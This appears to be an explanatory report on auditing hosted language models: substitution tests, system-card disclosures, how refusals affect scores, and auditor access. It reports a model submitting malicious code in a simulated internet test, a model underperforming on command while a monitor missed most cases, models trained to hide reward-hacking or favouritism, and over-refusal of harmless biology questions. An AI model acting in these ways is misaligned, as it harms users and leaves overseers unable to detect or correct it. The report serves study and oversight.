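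It would probably also have missed Fable 5's hidden safeguard, which acted on particular requests and not on the letter "x". All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, even when the alteration applied to every request, because LoRA changes the model so little. A change that only shortens replies could also leave the first token unchanged.

Auditors also can't always get these probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded returned them.

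The table compares the four tests.

| Test | Trusted reference | API calls | Cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of replies | A trusted copy, or an earlier sample from the same API | About 250 | Under $1 per audit | Light quantization; diversion of a few calls |
| Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test | A local copy with its word probabilities | 100, plus 10,000 local replies | The API calls and the local computing | 8-bit versions |
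| Fang and colleagues' fingerprints | The official API | A few dozen batches | Up to $0.67 per audit | Added instructions; quantization; diversion of a few calls |
| Chauvin and colleagues' probability tracking | Earlier probabilities from the same endpoint | One an hour | About $0.14 a year | Changes that affect only certain requests |

An operator usually has to test a closed model against the provider's own earlier output. This comparison can show that the service has changed since the first sample, but not that the first sample came from the advertised model. If the provider had been serving a cheaper version from the start, every later test would pass. Cryptographic proof of which model ran would reveal the substitution, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

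### When the provider can recognise a test

The results of a black-box audit reflect exactly how a system would behave in practice, an advantage listed by Cen and Alur, only if the provider treats the auditor's calls like everyone else's. Zhu and colleagues describe a dishonest provider that chooses a model for each request based on its content or the account's history. If that provider sends every test prompt to the genuine model, the auditor compares that model with itself. The results are then equally likely whether the provider is honest or dishonest (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they give no evidence about which model ordinary customers receive.

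Providers can recognise some tests more easily than others. Repeated requests to continue a Wikipedia passage look unusual, as does an account that sends the letter "x" every hour. A provider could store the old probabilities for "x" and return them after changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would damage the provider's reputation more than the hidden update.

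The rank-based test is harder for a provider to recognise, because each prompt comes from an ordinary conversation and goes to the API only once. The airline could even use its passengers' real questions if it had a trusted copy to compare with. But Zhu and colleagues have not tested the method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Fang and colleagues can replace their questions cheaply and rewrite them in different styles. Four alternative formats each detected all ten substitutions tested, with no false alarms in five checks. However, Fang and colleagues do not claim the method is secure against a provider that recognises every question.

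A provider can also obstruct a test without meaning to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token test there. It did not add this requirement to its own API. Chauvin and colleagues give no reason for the change, and it may have had nothing to do with audits. Safeguard classifiers could interfere too. A long series of questions about chemicals and drugs might trigger a biology check, and the auditor would then be testing a fallback model. Engineers should check the `model` field and any refusal category before concluding that a provider has secretly switched models.

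### A difference without a reason

Zhu and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' method to test Mistral's model on Hugging Face's hosted service, and it detected a difference in every trial. The cause was a missing space at the start of each reply. After they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The method had correctly detected a difference in the text, but this did not prove that the service was running a cheaper model.

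They could find the cause because they had a copy of the model and could inspect both sets of replies. Chauvin and colleagues usually could not. Their method does not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. They argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects the output, since such changes can make research impossible to reproduce. This is a reasonable case for disclosure, but a detected change does not necessarily harm customers, because two endpoints can differ clearly in their wording and still be about equally useful. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between two endpoints' replies explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy.

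Fang and colleagues tested 42 endpoints on 11 reseller platforms, and 12 failed. Ten of the 12 were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive models in the survey. Failures were also more common on the resellers' cheaper tiers. One would expect this pattern if some resellers were substituting cheaper models to save money. Fang and colleagues are similarly cautious, however, and treat a failure as a reason to investigate. They say that finding the cause would take independent evidence.

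Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about changes the team had detected earlier in 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

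## What system cards disclose and what they leave out

Lambda and Nebius AI would not tell Chauvin and colleagues what had changed on their servers. Providers of the best-known models publish much more about their systems, mostly in system cards. An operator who has found a drop in quality through testing can look in these cards for possible causes.

A fixed list of questions helps when reading a system card. The table applies such a list to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published on September 3 and had revised several times by September 29.

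| Operator's question | Answer | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Which configuration did the provider test? | Partly | For many tests, whether safeguards were on, but not for a test by a UK government institute |
| Which classifiers run in production? | Disclosed | A two-stage check for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a separate monitor for agents that exceed their instructions |
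| How often do they stop harmless requests, by category? | Partly | One outside test for biology; OpenAI's own tests of the classifiers use deliberately hard examples |
| Where are the thresholds? | Not found | Only a remark that those for the agent monitor are conservative |
| How does the provider route requests? | Partly | Accounts it considers higher-risk get stricter behaviour from the model, but the criteria are missing |
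| What instructions does the provider add? | Partly | That its own products carry a standard prompt, without the text |
| What has changed since release? | Partly | A dated log of changes to the card itself |
| What access did outside testers have? | Partly | Details for several named testers; four red-teaming companies remain anonymous |

OpenAI explains some of the gaps by saying that the chapter on safeguards summarises a longer internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep thresholds secret, since someone who knew them could write requests that stay just below them. It is a weaker reason to omit false-alarm rates. If a classifier blocks, say, 2% of harmless chemistry questions, a chemistry teacher would like to know that, and the figure would not help anyone get a harmful question through.

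Anthropic (2026) answers two of the questions more fully in its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company says it will note throughout the card whether it tested Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, or Fable 5, which has them. It also explains what happens in each product when a classifier stops a request, and says that fallback is always on in some Claude products.

Part of that explanation is out of date. The card describes the fallback as the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 in June. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and 5.5, but according to its help pages, Fable 5's cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

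### The tested model and the deployed system

OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks and its jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers that surround it in production. This makes sense for safety, because a model that behaves well alone does less damage if a classifier fails. But operators get the model and the classifiers together, so tests of the model alone probably understate how often harmless requests fail.

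The biology results suggest that safeguards make Astra refuse more harmless requests. Without classifiers, Astra avoided unnecessary refusals on 97.8% of OpenAI's harmless biology prompts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards and found that it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests. The two tests used different prompts, so the classifiers may not explain the whole gap.

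The test conversations are also harder than ordinary ones. OpenAI builds its "Production Benchmarks" around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It gave the same warning in February in the GPT-5.3-Codex card. An operator therefore cannot reliably estimate its own failures by multiplying a card's failure rate by its number of requests.

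Instructions can change the results as much as classifiers do. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, with and without a "confirmation policy" that told them when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. OpenAI labels the version with the policy as the default for users, but an operator that builds its own agent and writes its own instructions may see rates closer to those measured without the policy.

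In its June card, Anthropic reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It says that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this and some child-safety problems. But that prompt belongs to Anthropic's own chat product. A company that builds a wellbeing service on the API supplies its own system prompt, so it cannot assume that it has the fix.

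A card sometimes omits the configuration where it matters most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked unrelated open-source projects, for instance by submitting malicious code under invented identities. Other AI models simulated the internet and everything on it, so nobody was harmed. Astra attacked such projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

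OpenAI does not state in its summary of this test whether its production classifiers were running. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the cyber classifiers were off. The result is therefore evidence about what the model tends to do, and customers might see fewer such attacks because the classifiers would stop some. Someone who read only the card could easily conclude that the safeguards had failed.

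SecureBio tested three configurations of Astra, all of which appear under the same name. For the virology tests, it used a pre-release version with the classifiers off. To test whether Astra could reproduce biological AI models from published papers, it used a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual restrictions on biology. That version reached 83% of the published performance, but ordinary customers cannot use it. For the refusal test, SecureBio used a third configuration with safeguards. Each configuration suits its test, but only the third is close to what an operator would get.

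Labels can also be wrong. According to the June 11 changelog, the first edition of the Fable 5 card mislabeled figures in three sections as "Mythos" instead of "Fable". For two days, readers saw Fable's results under the name of Mythos, the less restricted product.

### Counting refusals in a benchmark score

A benchmark score also depends on how the tester counts questions the model declines to answer. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63.33%, but its score rose to 90.00% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. These scores correspond to 38 and 54 questions marked correct, so whether Astra exceeds the expert baseline of 80% depends on how OpenAI counts 16 questions.

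| Treatment of the 16 questions | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38/60 = 63.3% | How often the model gives a customer the right answer |
| Count them as right | 54/60 = 90.0% | An upper limit on what the model knows |
| Leave them out | 38/44 = 86.4% | How accurate the model is when it does answer |
| Give them to a fallback model | Between 63.3% and 90.0% | How often a customer gets the right answer from the two models together |

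OpenAI uses the second method to judge how dangerous a model might be, so that refusals do not hide a capability. SecureBio leaves refusals out of its virology scores. Both approaches are reasonable, but an operator choosing a model for laboratory work would want the first figure or the last.

Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a limited answer to 30% of the questions on this laboratory test, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so on 0.1%. OpenAI attributes the apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's score to those refusals. Someone comparing only the raw scores might have concluded that GPT-5.2 Thinking knew less biology.

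When Fable 5's classifiers trigger, another model often answers instead. Anthropic says Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. A high Fable 5 score on a cybersecurity test may therefore depend heavily on answers from Opus 4.8. Such a score is a fair measure of the product, but it's misleading as a measure of Fable 5's own ability. This is why the two Vals AI scores for Fable 5 differed so widely.

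Testers can unintentionally reach different scores for the same model if they handle refusals differently. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the institute's Inspect testing software, explains that Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary reply by default. The refused task then typically scores zero, just like a task the model tried and failed. Testers can instead have Inspect report refusals as errors, or let a fallback model answer and record which model did so.

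The fallback setting works only on Anthropic's own API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, Inspect ignores it and shows a warning. Two testers could run the same benchmark on the same model with the same settings and publish different scores because one used Anthropic's API and the other used Amazon's platform. A score for a model like Fable 5 is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the platform, the fallback setting and the share of answers that came from another model.

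### Practices that outside tests would miss

The best argument for system cards is that they reveal practices outsiders could hardly discover by testing. An auditor could test Astra for months from an ordinary account without learning that OpenAI had trained it to apply two refusal policies to cybersecurity requests. OpenAI can switch on the stricter one for accounts it considers higher-risk. The model then refuses most of the "dual-use" requests (those with both defensive and offensive uses) that it would normally accept.

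A security company whose account moved to the stricter policy would find Astra suddenly more cautious, though the model's name would be the same under both policies. Without the system card, the company would probably suspect a model update. The card gives it a specific explanation to test, for example by comparing its results with those of another organisation.

The card also explains some of the pauses in streamed replies. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's internal activations. If the pattern of activations suggests that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the stream while another check determines whether to block the reply.

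Some refusals reflect the customer's level of access more than the model's ability. OpenAI tested Astra on building demonstration exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a software flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. A security company testing Astra under standard access could find that it rarely completes these tasks and wrongly conclude that it can't.

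Cards are most credible when they contain findings that embarrass the provider. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for catching misbehaviour than its predecessor's. When researchers told Astra to do badly on coding tasks on purpose and avoid detection, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught 2.1% of the cases. On a test of dangerous knowledge, that layer caught almost no deliberate underperformance by either Astra or its predecessor, even when the researchers had not asked the models to hide it. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

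Customers could not have run this experiment, because they have neither Astra's full reasoning nor OpenAI's monitor. The experiment also affects how much weight they should give the rest of the card, because a model that deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous skills would look safer than it is. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to underperform, so the experiment does not show that Astra does this unprompted.

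AISI also found that, during its tests, the API often failed to return summaries of Astra's reasoning. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% were missing. AISI did not establish whether this would continue after release. Still, an engineer whose logs lack summaries now has a reason to suspect the API before searching the airline's own code for a fault.

Outsiders also learned of Fable 5's silent safeguards from a system card. But a provider could leave such a practice out with little risk of exposure, because outsiders cannot detect it. Operators can usually believe a provider that discloses an intervention in a card, but a card that mentions none is much weaker evidence that none exists.

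### What reports say about their own tests

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined how well evaluation reports explain the circumstances of their tests. They chose 20 reports that developers and outside bodies published on leading AI systems between 2023 and 2025, including system cards for Claude and OpenAI's o1. They scored each report by hand on nine elements, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account.

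| Element | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justification of the methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. "Access and resources" covers details an operator would want to know, such as whether the safeguards were on and how much time the evaluators had. Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on this, and none gave a comprehensive account. "Integrity" covers how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them, and 17 reports left it out.

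Disclosure varied even within one company. Four Google DeepMind documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication. The last score was the highest in the sample, so Google could evidently write a fuller report than its other three.

The scores measure how openly a report describes a test, not how good the test was. A report that admitted it had no outside review, and justified this, would get full marks for that element. Staufer and colleagues also selected the reports themselves, and 20 reports are too few to estimate how common an omission is across the industry. All 20 are older than the 2026 cards.

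The Astra card gives more detail about access than most of that sample did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. Astra mentioned the possibility of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence because of this and the short testing period. Without those details, readers would probably have found the low rates more reassuring than Apollo did.

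Staufer and colleagues propose a checklist, the "audit card", that providers could include in a system card. It would help readers interpret a test. However, Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders cannot verify which system a provider is serving, and an audit card would not solve that problem.

### Corrections and changes of wording

OpenAI and Anthropic correct their cards after publication and usually list the changes at the front. Some corrections affect results that customers may already have used. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had misconfigured the test. The incorrect scores had been public for 19 days.

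Other corrections concern how the company trained or tested a model. Anthropic first reported in its Opus 4.5 card that, of the puzzles in the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1, it had trained the model only on the public training set. In November 2025 it corrected the card to say that the training data also included the public test puzzles. The correction did not invalidate the published score, which came from a separate set of puzzles that Anthropic had not used in training. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed its description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Anyone who tried to reproduce that test in the six days between the card's release and the correction could have given the model too few tokens.

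Even a one-word edit to a card can matter. In February 2026, Anthropic edited a commitment in its Opus 4.6 card that had covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it now covers "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the edit made the text match the original wording in the Opus 4.5 card. Another copy of the Opus 4.6 card from Anthropic, at a different web address, has no changelog. An auditor who cites a card should therefore record its address and edition date, and preferably save a copy.

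A changelog also depends on how the company chooses to describe a change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects to how Anthropic presented a new definition of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The earlier description covered models that could significantly help people trying to develop such weapons, while the new one requires a model to be able to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic called this a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card but a revision in its own policy document. thezvi thinks it weakens the policy because fewer models would cross the threshold.

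The new definition may soon have made a practical difference. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold, but also that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced groups. Under the earlier wording, as thezvi describes it, that second finding might have been enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic published both findings, but readers can make this comparison only if they know that the definition changed.

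These logs record changes to the document more than changes to the service. All six entries in the Astra log concern explanations, test results or new appendices, and none records a change to a production classifier. Anthropic announced the retraining of Fable 5's biology classifier in a separate post, so an operator that checked only the system card could have missed it.

### From published rates to one refusal

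SecureBio's test gives operators refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests in one category, which is rare. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted it to refuse and 4.7% of the harmless ones. Suppose a company runs a biology study tool on Astra and receives 10,000 questions a month, of which ten are harmful. If SecureBio's rates apply, Astra will refuse about eight harmful questions and 470 harmless ones, so about 98% of the refusals will be mistakes.

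Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 questions are harmful. Astra will refuse 829 harmful questions and 423 harmless ones, so only about 34% of the refusals will be mistakes. The published rates are the same in both cases. To use them, the company needs to estimate how many of its own users' questions are harmful, a number the provider may not know.

Even then, the result is approximate. SecureBio's harmless questions may be closer to the borderline than a student's, which would make the real false-alarm rate lower. SecureBio also counted replies that didn't substantively answer the question, and some of these might reach the company with no refusal in the status fields.

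If a student complains about one refused question, the company can now say the refusal was probably a mistake. The company still cannot tell from the card whether the model or a classifier refused, which rule applied, or whether the safeguards have changed since SecureBio tested them.

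## What each level of access lets an auditor find

The company with the biology study tool might learn why Astra refused the student's question if it could look inside the model, inspect the classifiers or read OpenAI's configuration. Each kind of access would give it different information, and the deepest would not necessarily be the most useful. Researchers have argued since 2024 about how useful each kind is, and have tested this by planting faults in models to see which auditors find them.

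### The case against black-box audits, and a reply

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why auditors need more than inputs and outputs. One is that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a hidden trigger. Another is that the results depend on which inputs the auditor chooses. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

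An auditor with black-box access also cannot study the parts of a system separately, such as the model and its input or output filters, because they see only the final reply.

API access also limits how well auditors can explain a model's behavior and how well developers can repair it. Auditors often change part of an input and watch whether the output changes, but many methods of this kind do not reliably identify causes. Asking the model is no better, because its account of a decision tends not to match the reasoning behind it. If the engineers ask the model why it was vague about refunds, its answer is weak evidence. When auditors find a fault from outside, developers can do little with the findings except train the model on the failed examples, which may leave the cause in place.

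Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that she does not rely on invented inputs. She uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how a system treated real people. If a healthcare algorithm treats Black patients badly, she counts that as a finding regardless of how the algorithm works inside. She agrees that black-box access hides components and gives little help with repairs, but she thinks an auditor should only decide whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to find out where. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have an incentive to find them. She considers explanations of how algorithms reach decisions almost always nonsense.

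O'Neil wants to measure an outcome, while Casper and colleagues also want to explain it. O'Neil's method is enough for the airline to find out whether its tool gives vaguer answers to passengers who write in Spanish. It is probably better than studying weights, because a thousand real conversations show the harm directly. But the airline could not learn from those conversations whether to complain to its provider or rewrite its own instructions.

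O'Neil's method also requires more access than "black box" suggests. She gets historical data from the companies she audits, or through regulators that insist on it. Such data would probably count as outside-the-box access under Casper and colleagues' definitions, and an auditor with only an API account would not have it. Historical data can't reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

Casper and colleagues argue that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which testing from outside rarely can. Their example is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. From outside, an auditor can only collect cases in which the model doesn't tailor its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user seems conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably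 isn't representing the information it would need to tailor its answers.

### A model with a hidden objective

In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring used to train it and to hide that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not. The API team was therefore the only one that failed.

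The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only four teams. The successful team that Goyal and colleagues describe also had two advantages over the API team: access to the weights and to the training data. The training data, which is outside-the-box information, might have been enough without the weights.

An auditor can use user persona sampling without reading the weights or the training data. The auditor gives the model the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it write the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide something as an assistant may reveal it when writing as a user.

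People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, run on Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to confess it. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

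The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with its best tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, which the model being audited continued as raw text without speaker labels. No white-box tool did as well. One of them pushed the model's activations towards honesty and lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the model's answers often included confessions to faults it did not have, which misled the agent.

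These numbers partly reflect how well this agent used its tools. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that they deliberately trained each behaviour into the models, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by accident.

The agent also had broader black-box access than the airline. Sheshadri and colleagues call tools black-box if they don't read the model's internals, but their best black-box tools need control over the raw text that enters the model. Hosted chat APIs usually don't give users that control because they add the turn markers themselves. Black-box audits also work better on models that often state their planted bias. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors' success rose with how often a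 model did this (a correlation of 0.79).

One of the hidden behaviours resembles a safeguard that depends on who the customer is. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a tool had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

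The clue existed because training had put the favouritism into the weights. If a provider's software had instead picked out the same people from a list of accounts, the model would have contained no evidence of the favouritism.

### How far more queries can replace access

Companies resist giving auditors access to their models, so Goyal and colleagues asked whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to stand in for auditors. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it got, and how many parameters the probe had. They ran each combination 64 times, on three tasks.

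The fairness task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

If a model approves 70% of one group and 55% of the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is as expected, since the gap depends only on the model's outputs. The result supports O'Neil's view for questions of this kind.

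The manipulation task was to catch a developer that gives false answers to an auditor. For example, if a bank's model would reject an applicant, the developer finds a very similar applicant whom the model would approve and reports that result instead. With only yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. It did much better with access to the model's raw score and hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output).

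In the lie-detection task, the probe had to distinguish lies from honest replies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Greater access helped here too, but almost all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output.

The table gives the average effects. For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest reply as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1.

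| Task | More access | More queries | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulation | Score rises from 0.50 by about 0.19 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, but not if the probe sees only predictions | Rarely helps |
| Lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

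For lie detection, more transcripts could make up for most of the missing access to hidden layers, but not all of it. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. How much the extra transcripts helped also depended on the model. For Mistral's model, they could make up for the missing layers.

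The manipulation task resembles prompt modification, one of the methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. In both cases, the model gives a genuine answer to an input that the customer did not send. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that an auditor might detect the altered input from the model's internal computations, but that collecting more replies may not expose it. The comparison is loose, because a written reply reveals more about its input than a yes or no does. An auditor who could read the text that entered the model would not need a probe.

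An auditor would also struggle to train a probe to recognise deliberately weakened replies. Goyal and colleagues could train their probes because they knew which replies were lies, but outsiders have no labelled examples of a provider's silent interventions. Even a probe trained on examples of one method might miss another. With the most data and access, the lie detectors scored 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new types. Training on more transcripts often made them slightly worse on the new types, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the original type.

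### Clinical models with planted flaws

A hospital that buys a prediction model may be able to do little more than enter a patient's details and read off the risk. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an AI auditor could find serious flaws under those conditions. They used records from a large stroke trial to train eight models that predict death or disability from 25 facts about a patient. They then made 24 flawed copies, each with one of three kinds of flaw:

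- The model underestimates the risk for one group of patients, by enough to turn a 50% risk into about 27%.
- It reverses the effect of a known risk factor, such as age.
- Its predicted risk jumps suddenly at an arbitrary point, for example at a certain blood pressure.

GPT-6 Astra audited the models without information about which ones had flaws. It wrote code that sent data on invented patients to a model and received a predicted risk for each. Most audits took about 16 minutes and a dozen rounds of code, although one round could test many patients.

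Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found all 24 flaws, but they designed it for these three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of known risk factors. Astra had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw, so the study does not show how well it would do without being told what kinds of flaw to look for.

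Astra also reported many problems that failed Liu and Yang's test, 60% of the 1,089 they could check. Most of these described something real but small, but about 15% of the 1,089 described something that was not in the model. Astra listed an average of 17 problems per run for clean models and 10 for flawed ones. If the airline used such an auditor, it could expect a long list of suspicions even when nothing serious was wrong. The order of the list would help, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

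Liu and Yang repeated part of the test with white-box access. They gave Astra the weights of two neural networks without planted flaws and asked it for a simpler formula that imitated each one. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% when Astra could only send queries. The difference is tiny, but the comparison covered only two networks and did not test whether the weights help to find a flaw.

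*Computation, not weight access* (2026), an earlier study, compared the two kinds of access more fully, using simulated patients. Astra had to find a relationship planted in a network, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. When it could run calculations on networks with 3,457 and 38,401 weights, it succeeded in all 12 runs with the weights and all 12 without them. When it had to read the 3,457 weights as text and could not run code, it found the two-value relationship in only one of three runs under the standard instructions. For these networks, being able to calculate mattered more than seeing the weights.

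Part of the reason is that these models take at most 25 inputs and return an exact number, so an auditor can change one input at a time and map how the risk responds. A safeguard classifier, by contrast, reads free text, and the auditor usually gets back a refusal category with no score. Where a provider does return scores, as Google Cloud can for its configurable filters, an auditor could use a similar method, but would need permission to send many near-identical requests because they might look like an attempt to get around the safeguard.

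### What a provider can offer an auditor

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Jacob Charnock and four co-authors, distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and the time an evaluator gets, and argues that these generally cannot replace each other. For example, an evaluator with every document but only API access to the model might still miss a backdoor. Time is often short. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, although the European Union's code of practice for AI models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

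The taxonomy is meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, but several of its items would help an auditor investigate a suppressed reply.

| What the auditor gets | Where it belongs in the taxonomy | What it could show about a suppressed reply |
|---|---|---|
| A switch to turn classifiers on and off | Black-box access | Whether a classifier makes the difference when the auditor resends the request |
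| The system prompt | Minimal information | The standing instructions, but not text added to one request |
| The classifiers' responses | Grey-box access | What the classifiers decide about the resent request |
| Full access to the classifiers | White-box access | Which passage triggers them |
| Filter thresholds | Substantial information in one list, the highest access level in another | How close the request is to being blocked |
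| Routing rules | Not listed | – |
| The provider's log of the original request | Not listed | – |

Charnock and colleagues count the switch that turns off the classifiers as black-box access because the auditor still sees only inputs and outputs, but operators do not normally have one. With it, an auditor could send the student's question to Astra 20 times with the classifiers on and 20 times with them off. If Astra refused every time with them on and never with them off, a classifier would almost certainly be the cause. The auditor would have distinguished the filter's effect from the model's without seeing any weights, which Casper and colleagues say black-box access prevents.

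Routing rules are probably missing from the taxonomy because someone testing for dangerous capabilities wants a specific model and doesn't care which one an ordinary customer would get. An auditor whose agreement copied the taxonomy's highest level might therefore still be unable to explain why a request went to a weaker model.

### Why providers limit access

Providers limit access partly to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that the probabilities an API returns can reveal details of a model's design, such as the size of its layers. Details about training data could help competitors copy how a company selects its data. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

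A related worry is that someone could copy the whole model by stealing its weights. Apollo Research, which contributed to the paper by Casper and colleagues, takes this threat seriously because a thief could misuse the model or publish it. Keeping auditors to an API reduces the risk of copying but does not remove it. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary API access lets people distil a model, extract some of its training data or work out parts of its design.

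Giving auditors more access can create security and privacy problems. An auditor who studies a classifier closely will learn how to get past it, and a leak of the auditor's notes would help attackers. Logs and training data can contain personal information. Supervising auditors also takes staff time, and a long audit may delay a release.

Casper and colleagues suggest a less flattering motive. Deeper access could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which might damage a company's reputation or lead to lawsuits. They also cite a claim Google made while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The clinical results now give it some support as a claim about measuring performance, but an auditor looking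 for a routing rule would need the code or configuration that contains it.

Providers can address some of these concerns by letting auditors run analyses on a model without copying its weights, or by having them work in a secure room on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. They also warn that remote access needs careful design, because some of a model's internal numbers could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

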